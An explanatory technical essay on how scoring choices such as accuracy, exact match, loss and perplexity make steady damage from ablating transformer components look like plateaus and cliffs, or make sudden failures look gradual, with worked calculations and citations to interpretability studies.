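# How the choice of metric affects apparent abruptness when parts of a trained network are ablated

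## Ablation curves and what their shape is taken to show

Ablation is the removal of part of a trained neural network to find out what that part contributed. The removed component can be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, a single weight, or anything else that can be taken out on its own. Researchers can remove more and more components, measure performance as they go, and plot an ablation curve, with the amount removed on the horizontal axis and a score on the vertical axis. Some curves slope down steadily. Others stay flat for a stretch (a plateau) and then fall steeply over a small further amount of ablation (a cliff). Researchers may read a cliff as a sign that the network relied on one shared mechanism that the ablation has just broken, and a steady slope as a sign that it relied on many separate rules that drop out a few at a time. How well the shape supports these interpretations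 depends a good deal on which score is plotted.

### From a prompt to an answer

The experiments mostly concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$,

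$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

In the simplest procedure, the answer is the token with the highest logit. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged.

The logits come out of a long addition. At each position in the text the network holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which starts out encoding little more than the token at that position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Attention layers, which consist of several heads working in parallel, bring in information from other positions. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron), which consist of neurons, transform what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as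 the channel through which all the layers communicate. They also showed that the heads within one attention layer contribute separate terms to the sum, although the standard formula stacks their outputs and multiplies the stack by a single matrix. After the last of $L$ layers the stream is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the initial encoding of the token and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers.

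A final matrix, the unembedding, converts $h_L$ into logits. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding, so each logit is also a sum, with one term per component. (Layer normalisation, a rescaling step just before the unembedding, complicates this slightly.) Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) base much of their advice about measurement in *How to use and interpret activation patching* on this fact. They point out that a component can easily increase the gap between two logits by one, but cannot easily multiply the gap by 1.5 or add 0.20 to a probability.

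Researchers disagree about how much the sum implies. Elhage and colleagues say the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure". *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on a Columbia University site, objects that the sum describes one run of the network and predicts little about an altered run. Deleting a term changes the input to every later layer, which passes it through non-linear functions, so the later terms change too. A network with no residual stream can be written as a sum in the same sense, and on this account the only dependable linear step is the one from the last layer to the logarithms of the probabilities. The objection seems right. The architecture therefore does not guarantee additivity, the property that removing two components does as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each alone, so experimenters have to check for it on a stated scale.

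### Taking a component out

There are three common ways to remove a component. Zero ablation sets its output to zero. Mean ablation substitutes the output's average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Resample ablation substitutes the output that the same component produces on a different input; other papers call it noising, counterfactual ablation or, more loosely, activation patching. Whichever method the experimenter uses, the effect is a difference between two scores. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of removing a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ as

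$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the network, $\tilde h_S$ is the substituted output and $M$ is a scoring rule. An ablation effect therefore has no size until somebody has picked $M$.

The result also depends on what replaces the component's output. Zeroing removes everything the component contributes, whereas resampling, which substitutes its output on another input, removes only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping outputs between these prompts reveals the components that deal with the person but misses those that only register that the answer is a country, even if they are necessary.

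*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all three methods on the same neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. The experiment removed the 0.1% of neurons with the strongest positive attribution for a given domain of tasks. Under all three methods, accuracy on a domain fell more when its own neurons were removed than when another domain's were. But resampling produced the largest drops, because the substituted values push the network towards a wrong answer instead of just removing information. Two curves for the same components can therefore differ in depth only because the experimenters used different replacement values.

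### Drawing the curve

A single ablation gives one point on a curve. To plot the whole curve, an experimenter has to choose which components to remove, what order to remove them in, which inputs to test the damaged network on, and how to score its performance.

The order in which components are removed can affect the shape of an ablation curve. One natural method is to ablate components one at a time, rank them by the damage, and then remove them cumulatively from the top or bottom of the ranking. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that some networks contain backup heads, which do little until another head is disabled and then take over part of its function. In the case they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution to the logits. Single ablations understate the importance of both heads, and a cumulative curve may steepen when the second is removed.

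The last choice is which score to use. In the table, $c$ is the correct token, $a$ is one named wrong alternative, $p$ denotes the intact network's probabilities, and $q$ denotes the probabilities after ablation.

| Score | Formula | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $p_c$ | continuous |
| Log-probability | $\log p_c$ | continuous |
| Logit difference | $z_c - z_a$ | continuous |
| Logit margin | $z_c - \max_{v\neq c} z_v$ | continuous |
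| Log-odds | $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$ | continuous |
| Loss (cross-entropy, in nats) | $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{c,i}$, over $N$ tokens | continuous |
| Perplexity | $e^{\text{loss}}$ | continuous |
| KL divergence | $\sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$ | continuous |
| Accuracy | share of inputs whose logit margin is above 0 | thresholded |
| Exact match | 1 if every token of the answer is right, otherwise 0 | thresholded |

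A continuous metric changes slightly when the output probabilities change slightly, while a thresholded metric changes only when some underlying quantity crosses a cut-off. Logit difference is easy to confuse with logit margin, but it compares the correct answer with one alternative chosen in advance, so it can stay positive even when a third token has the highest logit. The margin is positive exactly when the model's answer is correct. One weakness of continuous metrics is that they can saturate, barely changing while the logits still change. Log-probability saturates once the correct answer is close to certain.

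Published ablation curves include both abrupt and gradual declines. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) progressively masks neurons in two models that describe images. In one of them, InstructBLIP, a measure of how well the text fits the picture fell from 30 to 20 over the first 1,100 steps, while perplexity rose only modestly. At about step 1,200 the output collapsed, and perplexity rose at least a thousandfold. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) applies lesions of increasing strength to language models and scores them on the aphasia quotient, a clinical grade of language impairment, which fell steadily in every model. The two experiments differ in the networks, the components and the score, so their curves are not enough to conclude that the image models have a shared core and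 the language models do not.

### One shared representation or many rules

Interpretations of cliffs and slopes draw on two accounts of how a network might work. In one, many different outputs depend on a single internal representation, a bottleneck, so damaging it affects them all. In the other, the network is a heuristic ensemble, or bag of heuristics, made up of many separate simple rules that each cover some inputs and whose contributions add up to the answer.

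Othello-GPT is a concrete example of the bottleneck. It is an eight-layer transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict the next legal move in Othello from only the list of moves so far. A single move can flip discs far across the board, so legality depends on the whole position, which the network never receives. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found that the residual stream nevertheless represents the position. By about the fourth layer, each square has one direction that records whether its disc belongs to the player about to move and another that records whether the square is empty. Together these directions take up about a quarter of the stream's 512 dimensions. Nanda describes many early circuits that jointly compute one board state and many late circuits that each use it. For example, one late neuron appears to respond when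 a certain square is empty, its diagonal neighbour holds an opponent's disc and the next square along that diagonal holds the player's own, which makes the empty square a legal move.

The network did not have to work this way. Nanda remarks that a set of "dumb heuristics" would probably have needed far fewer resources, but led to worse play. One such heuristic might link a recent move near a corner to the legality of playing in that corner, without representing the board.

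Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", turn the distinction into a definition. They split the network's computation into a first half $f_1$, which produces an internal state, and a second half $f_2$, which produces the output. If $\alpha$ is the process that turns a state of the world $w$ into the network's input, the internal state contains a world model when some simple function $g$ satisfies

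$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi(w),$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is a simple description of the world, such as the contents of each square. In practice $g$ is often a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the internal state. For the model to count as learned, an equally simple function of the raw input must not give the same result. Perfect accuracy is no substitute: a lookup table from move sequences to tic-tac-toe positions makes no errors and, on this definition, models nothing. And since a network may hold information it never uses, researchers also alter the representation and check that the output follows.

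Ablation should degrade outputs a few at a time in a heuristic ensemble, but all together in a network with a bottleneck. Let $m_j$ be the logit margin of output $j$. In a heuristic ensemble, $m_j = \sum_i r_{ij}$, where $r_{ij}$ is the contribution of rule $i$ to output $j$ and is zero for most outputs, so removing one rule hurts only the few outputs it covers. With a bottleneck, $m_j = F_j(b)$, where $F_j$ is output $j$'s own function of a shared internal state $b$, so damage to $b$ affects every output.

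However, if $b$ degrades in small steps and each $F_j$ is smooth, all the margins will fall together gradually. Interpreting a sudden drop as evidence of a bottleneck therefore also requires assuming that the shared representation fails all at once, which does not follow from the equations.

Some good evidence for shared representations does not depend on the shape of any curve. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers replaced Claude's internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while it answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers switched to the Chinese ones. If Claude had stored the country separately for each type of question, a single swap could have changed at most one answer. However, a bottleneck for some outputs can be irrelevant to others. When the researchers deleted the whole set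 of patterns that includes the one for "France", multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, but fluency and multiple-choice performance stayed roughly the same.

A network can also use a shared representation at one depth and separate, specialized components at another. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that transformers trained on several variants of Othello use one common board representation, plus a small separate feature that determines which rules apply. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer on solutions to Sudoku puzzles. Its middle layers track which digits each row, column and box already contains, while the last MLP layer has neurons that each detect when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. Ablating those neurons should reduce performance piecemeal, even though they rely on a shared board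 representation.

The choice of task matters in the same way. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a network trained on random walks through Manhattan. They found an accurate street map inside it, although earlier researchers had inferred from its faulty routes that it had no coherent map. They also found a separate "goal compass" that encodes the direction of the destination. Ablating the compass left the network's moves legal but badly impaired its ability to reach distant destinations, so an experimenter who scored only legality would have found almost no damage.

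### The same damage, drawn twice

Suppose a network answers a hundred questions, each with a logit margin of 4.8, and each component removed lowers every margin by 0.5. The ablation curve for average logit margin is a straight line that passes below zero at the tenth removal. The curve for accuracy stays at 100% for nine removals and drops to 0% at the tenth, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin. Although both curves come from the same network and the same ablations, the straight line suggests that many components contribute equally, while the sudden drop suggests that performance depended on the tenth component alone.

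Metrics also give different results on real networks. When Kniazev and Fijalkow probed the Sudoku network for the board state at later and later stages of a solution, the probes' exact-match accuracy fell towards zero because their cut-off had been fitted to emptier boards. A measure that does not depend on the cut-off stayed at its maximum throughout, so the representation had not decayed. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work on ablation in which language models kept their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with 40% of their layers removed, while their next-token prediction worsened in proportion to the number of layers removed.

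## How scoring turns steady damage into a cliff

In the hundred-question example, accuracy fell all at once because every question had the same margin. In real tests, margins vary between questions, many answers run to several tokens, and researchers often plot probability or loss instead of accuracy. The calculations below show how each of these differences changes the shape of the curve. They assume that every removal does equal harm to the network, so any plateau or cliff comes from the scoring.

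### Exact match on long answers

Suppose a network gets each token right with probability $p$, and its errors on different tokens are independent. It then gets all $L$ tokens of an answer right, and so scores an exact match, with probability

$$p^L = e^{-L\ell}, \qquad \ell = -\log p,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss per token. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use this formula to argue that some abilities which seem to appear suddenly in larger models are products of the metric (they went on to check it against GPT-3's arithmetic). For answers of ten tokens it gives:

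| $p$ | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.11 | 2 |

The last column approximates what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the output. This distance grows in proportion to the error rate, whereas exact match has already fallen 40 points when answers average half a wrong token. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) draws the same contrast for a record with $k$ fields. If each field is right with probability $s$, the expected share of correct fields is $s$, but the whole record is right with probability $s^k$. Near $s=1$, a one-point fall in $s$ lowers exact match by about $k$ points.

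This magnification makes a decline steeper but doesn't create a plateau before it. If each removal adds 0.02 nats to the loss per token, exact match on ten-token answers after $k$ removals is $e^{-0.2k}$, which falls from 100% to 82%, 67%, 55% and 45% over the first four removals. The decline is steepest at the start, with the first removal lowering exact match by 18 points and the fourth by 10. So if exact match holds steady for many removals and then collapses, answer length can't be the whole explanation. Either the loss per token stayed close to zero and then rose faster, or the formula does not apply.

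Plots against model size look different from ablation plots because they use a different horizontal axis and start at high loss. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that loss falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$, so that $\ell = (N/c)^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ negative, and they put $N$ on a logarithmic axis. With $\alpha=-0.5$ and $c$ = 1 billion, chosen for illustration, the loss per token at 1 billion, 10 billion, 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters is 1, 0.32, 0.10 and 0.03 nats, and exact match on ten tokens is 0.005%, 4%, 37% and 73%. The curve is flat for small models because their exact match is so close to zero that even a large change in loss barely affects it. Ablation starts from a trained network with low loss, where exact match falls most steeply as loss rises.

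On that logarithmic axis, longer answers shift the rise to the right without making it sharper. Going from one token to ten has the same effect as dividing the model's size by $10^{1/0.5}$, or 100, so the one-token curve already reaches 37% at 1 billion parameters. *Finite Certificates* derives the same shift for records with many fields.

### Where the formula breaks down

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, and defend the formula as a rough match to published curves. For a network that samples its output from its own probabilities, the formula doesn't require independence. The chance of sampling a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so $e^{-L\ell}$ is exact if $\ell$ is the mean loss per token on that answer. The formula can be inaccurate when $\ell$ is an average over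 many answers. Suppose half of a set of ten-token answers have a loss per token of 0 and half have 0.2. The average loss is 0.1, for which the formula gives a 37% chance of sampling the answer, but the true average chance is 57%.

One error can also make later errors more likely. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models repetitive, deterministic tasks of growing length. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on short sequences, then dropped to zero around a characteristic length, faster than an exponential would. The paper attributes this to earlier steps affecting the error rate of later ones. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues, by contrast, that most tokens are hardly at risk. It cites an estimate that only about 9% of tokens depend on distant context or general knowledge, while local regularities such as syntax determine the rest. A hundred-token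 answer with nine such tokens, each right 95% of the time, and 91 certain ones would score 63%, whereas the formula with $L=100$ and $p=0.95$ gives 0.6%. For an ablation curve, $L$ should therefore be something like the number of tokens that the damage can affect, which nobody knows in advance.

A more basic mismatch is that most tests use greedy decoding, in which the network outputs its highest-probability token, or top token, at each step. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) accordingly defines exact match as every target token being the network's top token. This requires all $L$ logit margins to be above zero, by any amount. A network that gives every correct token a probability of 0.6 therefore reproduces a ten-token answer every time, although it would sample that answer with a probability of only $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The loss can rise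 a lot before exact match changes, and the margins determine when it changes.

### Items that fail at different times

Let test item $i$ start with margin $m_i$, and let each removal lower every margin by $d$. After $k$ removals the item is still right if $m_i > kd$, so accuracy is simply the share of items whose original margin exceeded $kd$. If the margins follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

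$$\text{accuracy}(k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - kd}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the general version: a benchmark reports the probability that some underlying score exceeds a cut-off, and this can change sharply while the distribution of the score changes smoothly. With $\mu=8$ and $d=0.5$:

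| Removals | Mean margin | Accuracy, $\sigma=1$ | Accuracy, $\sigma=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 100% | 98% |
| 8 | 4 | 100% | 84% |
| 12 | 2 | 98% | 69% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | −2 | 2% | 31% |
| 24 | −4 | 0% | 16% |
| 32 | −8 | 0% | 2% |

The mean margin falls along the same straight line in both cases, but accuracy holds steady and then drops sharply with the narrow spread, while it declines gradually with the wide one. The fall from 98% to 2% takes $4\sigma/d$ removals, which is eight for $\sigma=1$ and 32 for $\sigma=4$. The calculation does not depend on the network's wiring. Both accuracy columns could come from the same network evaluated on two tests, a set of near-identical templated questions and a mixed exam.

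Zhao also warns about benchmarks that pool easy and hard items. Suppose half the items have a mean margin of 3 and the other half 13, each with a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy would drop to 50% around the sixth removal, stay there from about the tenth to the twenty-second, and drop to zero around the twenty-sixth. A reader could wrongly infer two mechanisms from these two cliffs.

Measurements on real networks support the idea that the items with margins near zero are the ones that change. Much of this evidence concerns quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits and so slightly perturbs the whole network. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies when quantization reverses the preferences of reward models, which are networks that score candidate responses. It measures each original margin between two responses in units of the typical noise that quantization adds to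 that model's margins. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 88.9% to 100% of the reversals came from margins within two units of zero. Predictions were less accurate for general language models acting as judges. In the worst case, the predicted share of changed decisions was 23.6% and the actual share was 37.6%.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) provides a closer test because it deletes whole layers. Its network, Laya, has 28 layers and 421 million parameters, and picks one of several named options. The paper measures the gap in log-probability between Laya's top option and the runner-up. The median gap was 5.7 on questions like those in its training data and 0.7 on questions from public benchmarks. The gap was below 1 for 4% of the familiar questions and 59% of the public ones. Deleting the top eight layers changed 2.5% of Laya's decisions on the familiar questions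 and 24.2% on the public ones. The same ablation of the same network would therefore look like a plateau or a decline depending on which questions a researcher used.

The margins may be shrinking even while accuracy stays flat. *HiFA4* (2026) compares a language model with 4-bit versions of itself on the questions that every version answers correctly. Accuracy on those questions is 100% by construction, but plain 4-bit quantization shifted the whole distribution of margins towards zero.

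### Removals that affect items unequally

Assuming that every margin falls by $d$ is a simplification, and real damage departs from it in at least three ways.

Damage can widen the gap between a model's top two tokens as well as narrow it. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models. At positions where the top two tokens were close, the gap narrowed about as often as it widened; the median share of downward shifts was 50.4%. Only a downward shift larger than the gap can change the top token, so the number of changed tokens depends mainly on how many gaps are near zero and how large the typical shift is. Most of these perturbations were mild, and heavier ablation may well shift the gaps in a more consistent direction.

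Upward shifts can also correct wrong answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) removed more and more of the last layers of Llama2-13B. The number of answers that switched between right and wrong rose almost linearly, but accuracy on the MMLU exam barely changed because switches in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while individual answers keep changing. Wrong answers change more easily because they tend to start with smaller margins. Under one 4-bit quantization scheme, Llama2-70B changed 13.2% of its wrong answers but only 5.0% of its right ones.

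A small extension of the formula allows for this. Let each removal change an item's margin by a random amount with mean $-d$ and standard deviation $s$, independently of the other removals. Then

$$\text{accuracy}(k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - kd}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + k s^2}}\right).$$

With $\mu=8$, $\sigma=1$, $d=0.5$ and $s=1$, accuracy is 91% after eight removals, 71% after twelve, 50% after sixteen and 33% after twenty. The decline is now gradual, although the mean margin and the original spread are the same as before. If $d$ is zero, so that the shifts have no preferred direction, accuracy is still 84% after 64 removals.

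The wiring may still matter through $s$, which should be large in a heuristic ensemble and smaller when the damage is to a shared representation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) makes a related argument about refusals of harmful requests. If a single critical layer determines refusal, the margins of all such requests should lie close together, so refusals should fail within a narrow range of damage. The paper offers this as intuition, not as a formal result. Even if it is right, a narrow cliff is weak evidence of a shared layer, since a set of very similar questions would also produce one. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter needs every item's margin before and after each ablation. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) takes such measurements for pairs of well-formed and faulty sentences, computing the difference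 in log-likelihood within each pair in the intact network and again after ablating features in a given layer.

Damage can also shrink margins proportionally instead of subtracting from them. Khan and Tiwari fitted a straight line relating Laya's margins before and after each intervention. With the top eight layers removed, the new margin was about 0.11 times the old one minus 0.18, so a typical margin of 5.7 fell to about 0.45. Only 2.4% of decisions changed, because multiplying a margin by a positive number cannot change its sign. A network whose margins halved with every removal would keep its accuracy until some other disturbance outweighed the remaining margins.

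For the top four layers, margins fell by 1.31 on average with a slope of 1.00, as the simple model assumes. The fitted line predicted that 7.6% of decisions would change, but only 0.4% did. The items with margins closest to zero must have lost much less than the average item. An accuracy curve calculated from the mean fall in margin would therefore have shown accuracy declining far too early.

### Long answers under greedy decoding

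Exact match under greedy decoding combines the effects of answer length and of the cut-off at zero. If the margins of the $L$ tokens are independent and each follows the same normal distribution, the whole answer is right with probability

$$\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-kd}{\sigma}\right)\right]^L.$$

With $\mu=8$, $\sigma=1$, $d=0.5$ and $L=10$:

| Removals | One token right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
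| 10 | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| 11 | 99.4% | 94.0% |
| 12 | 97.7% | 79.4% |
| 13 | 93.3% | 50.1% |
| 14 | 84.1% | 17.8% |
| 15 | 69.1% | 2.5% |
| 16 | 50.0% | 0.1% |

There is now a plateau, because single-token accuracy stays near 100% until the lower tail of the margins reaches zero. Exact match requires all ten tokens to be right, so it drops sharply once single-token accuracy starts to decline, falling from 99% to under 3% in five removals. It reaches 50% three removals earlier than single-token accuracy does. At the fifteenth removal, exact match is almost zero, but the network still gets more than two-thirds of tokens right and the mean margin is still positive.

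Widening the spread to $\sigma=4$ removes the plateau again. The intact network would then score 79% on ten-token answers, and its score would fall to 50% after four removals and 18% after eight.

This result also depends on the margins within an answer being independent. If all ten always rose and fell together, all ten tokens would fail at once and exact match would follow the single-token column. Real answers presumably fall somewhere between the two columns. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) builds a similar theory, in which small errors accumulate inside the network and a token comes out wrong when their combined size crosses a threshold. The paper contrasts this theory with the naive calculation that treats errors in different output tokens as independent, and argues that the errors are correlated because attention repeatedly processes the tokens through the same matrices.

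### Probability, loss and perplexity

Switching to a continuous metric removes the cut-off but leaves a good deal of curvature. For a choice between two answers with margin $m$,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = 1+e^{-m}.$$

For a single item that starts at $m=8$ and loses 0.5 with each removal:

| Removals | Margin | Probability | Loss | Perplexity |
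|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1.0003 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 20 | −2 | 0.12 | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| 24 | −4 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 56 |
| 32 | −8 | 0.0003 | 8.0 | 2,982 |

Plotted against the margin $m$, probability follows an S-curve, with a plateau at the top, a steep middle and a floor. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) analyses the removal of parts of a network as a shift in the logits that then passes through softmax. How much the probability changes depends on where on the curve the shift starts. Lowering the margin by 0.5 reduces the probability by 0.02 percentage points from $m=8$ and by 12 points from $m=0$.

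Loss is nearly flat at first and then climbs. In the table, the first twelve removals add 0.13 nats and the next twelve add 3.9. Each small reduction in the margin raises the loss by that reduction times $1-p$, which is close to zero while the network is confident and close to one after it has gone wrong. Zhao derives the same factor for training on human preferences, where a comparison the model already gets right by a wide margin hardly changes the model. So when the network starts out confident on an item, the loss on that item has a plateau and a bend even under steady damage, and an experimenter who plots loss to avoid the distortions of accuracy can still see both. Unlike accuracy, the loss eventually settles into a straight line, here with a slope of 0.5 nats per removal.

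Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which undoes the loss's logarithm. In the two-way case, it equals one plus the exponential of the negative margin, so soon after the margin falls below zero, each removal multiplies perplexity by about 1.65. On a linear axis, an exponential always seems to take off near the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. The thousandfold jump in InstructBLIP's perplexity corresponds to a rise in loss of at least 6.9 nats. That is severe damage, but about fourteen removals would raise the loss by as much in the steady network in the table.

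These curves also hold when there are more than two answers, if the log-odds of the correct answer replace the margin. The log-odds are never above the margin, and with $V$ options they are at most $\log(V-1)$ below it (1.1 for four options). Of the scores considered here, only the log-odds, the margin and the logit difference keep the scale on which the damage was steady. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of why language models miscount the letters in words, adopts the logit difference partly because it is a linear function of the residual stream. The paper also notes that subtracting the loss on one token from the loss on another gives the difference between their logits, because the normalising term in softmax is the same for every token.

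Removing layers from Laya produced a cliff in confidence, a continuous score, between four and seven layers, and a cliff in accuracy only after ten. The mean probability of its chosen option was 92% in the intact network, 82% with four layers removed and 35% with seven removed. Accuracy started at 87.3% and was still 86.9% with eight layers removed, then fell from 85.5% at ten layers to 43.3% at fourteen. The fall in confidence seems to have been largely a change of scale. With six layers removed, the typical mismatch between Laya's confidence and its accuracy had grown from 5.9% to 39.2%. Khan and Tiwari reduced it to 3.6% by dividing all the logits by a single fitted constant, an operation that cannot change which option ranks highest.

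Accuracy also can't be worked out from the probability of the correct answer alone. With four options, a correct answer at 0.40 ranks first if the others are at 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, but not if one of them is at 0.50. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that this matters for forecasting. On the science exam ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer tracked training compute closely for about 90% of questions. The figure fell to 40% after they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, and scoring by accuracy weakened the relation further. Similarly, an ablation can change accuracy by making one wrong option more probable, even if the probability of the correct answer stays the same.

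### Few test items and coarse steps

With $N$ test items, accuracy can only change in steps of $1/N$, a limit that Schaeffer and colleagues call resolution. A small test lengthens the flat parts at both ends of a curve, which makes the drop between them look more abrupt than it is. In the single-token example with $\sigma=1$, true accuracy after twelve removals is 97.7%, but a test of twenty items would give a perfect score 63% of the time. For ten-token answers after sixteen removals, the true exact-match rate is 0.1%, and a test of a hundred items would give a score of zero about nine times in ten.

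Chance can also produce a drop partway down the curve. When $\sigma=4$, the true curve never falls by more than 5 points per removal. The score on a ten-item test can only change in steps of 10 points, so most removals change nothing and the rest lower the score by 10 points or more. On average, one of the middle sixteen removals will turn two or more correct answers wrong at once, lowering the score by at least 20 points. An experimenter could easily mistake the component removed at that step for a critical one.

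Coarse ablation steps also make steady damage look abrupt, and adding test items does not help. Someone who removed components from the same network in blocks of 32 would record 98% and then 2%, with none of the slope between them. Whole layers are already large blocks. Laya's fall from 85.5% to 43.3% looks like one sudden drop if accuracy is measured only with ten and fourteen layers removed. With twelve and thirteen removed, accuracy was about 58% and 47%, so the decline is still steep but takes several layers. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same effect deliberately to make an ability seem to emerge in small image classifiers. They gave credit only for classifying a whole set of digits correctly, and sampling few model sizes made the jump look sharper.

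The stored numbers also have limited precision. Felicio found that in the 16-bit format many language models use, logits can only take values spaced 0.0625 to 0.25 nats apart. As a result, the top two tokens tied exactly at 0.15% to 6.21% of positions, depending on the model and the text, and these ties accounted for most of the changed tokens when the perturbation was very small. Khan and Tiwari stored probabilities to four decimal places, which caps a recorded margin at about 9.2. If damage lowered a margin from 12 to 10, their records would show no change, so rounding could add a short plateau to a plot of margins.

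Random variation between runs is easier to rule out. Khan and Tiwari reran the intact network with different batch sizes and with the questions in reverse order, and none of its 2,294 decisions changed.

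## How smooth scores hide sudden failures

A score can also make sudden failures look gradual. The simplest way is to average over abilities that fail at different points. Suppose a network has 100 skills, and each removal destroys one of them, taking that skill's logit margin from 6 to −6 in a single step. After $k$ removals the mean margin is $6-0.12k$, a straight line. Another network, in which every removal lowers all 100 margins by 0.12, has exactly the same mean. The individual margins differ completely:

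| Removals | Mean margin, both networks | One skill lost per removal: 10th percentile, median, 90th percentile | Steady damage: every skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 | −6, 6, 6 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 1.2 | −6, 6, 6 | 1.2 |
| 60 | −1.2 | −6, −6, 6 | −1.2 |
| 80 | −3.6 | −6, −6, 6 | −3.6 |

Accuracy misrepresents how abruptly both networks fail. When each of a hundred questions fails suddenly at a different removal, accuracy falls by only one point per removal. In the network with steady damage, as in the earlier hundred-question example, it drops from 100% to zero in a single removal.

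The width of the fall in a mean score depends on how long each item takes to fail and how far apart the failure points are. If every item's fall has the same shape, with a width of $w$ removals, and the failure points have a standard deviation of $s$, the fall in the mean has a width of $\sqrt{w^2+s^2}$. With $s=20$, this is 20 removals if each item fails instantly and 20.1 if $w=2$, a difference too small to see in an experiment.

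Averaging over repeated runs can also hide a sudden failure. Suppose one component out of 100 is critical, and an experimenter removes components in random order. In each run, performance drops sharply when the critical component is removed, but that is equally likely to happen at any of the 100 steps, so the average over many runs is a straight line. The same line would appear if all 100 components contributed equally. Averaging over training runs can hide a split between them in the same way. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that results across random seeds can form two separate groups, even when scored by a continuous loss.

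### Averages in real models

The best large-scale evidence for averaging comes from training, where loss falls smoothly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained language models more than a hundred times, with up to 6 billion parameters, and tracked the loss on individual tokens in their contexts. A token's loss typically stayed on a plateau, fell over a short interval and settled on a lower plateau. They fitted an S-curve to each token and called its centre $\tau$ the learning time. Once they lined the curves up by learning time, the falls had very similar shapes, so the rate at which mean loss falls is roughly

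$$-\frac{dL}{da} \approx \int p(\tau)\, g(a-\tau)\, d\tau,$$

where $a$ is the amount of training, $p$ is the distribution of learning times and $g$ is the shared shape of a single token's fall. This reconstruction closely matched the measured rate, and it also worked when $a$ was the amount of data or the size of the model. The shape of the mean came mostly from $p$, that is, from when tokens were learned.

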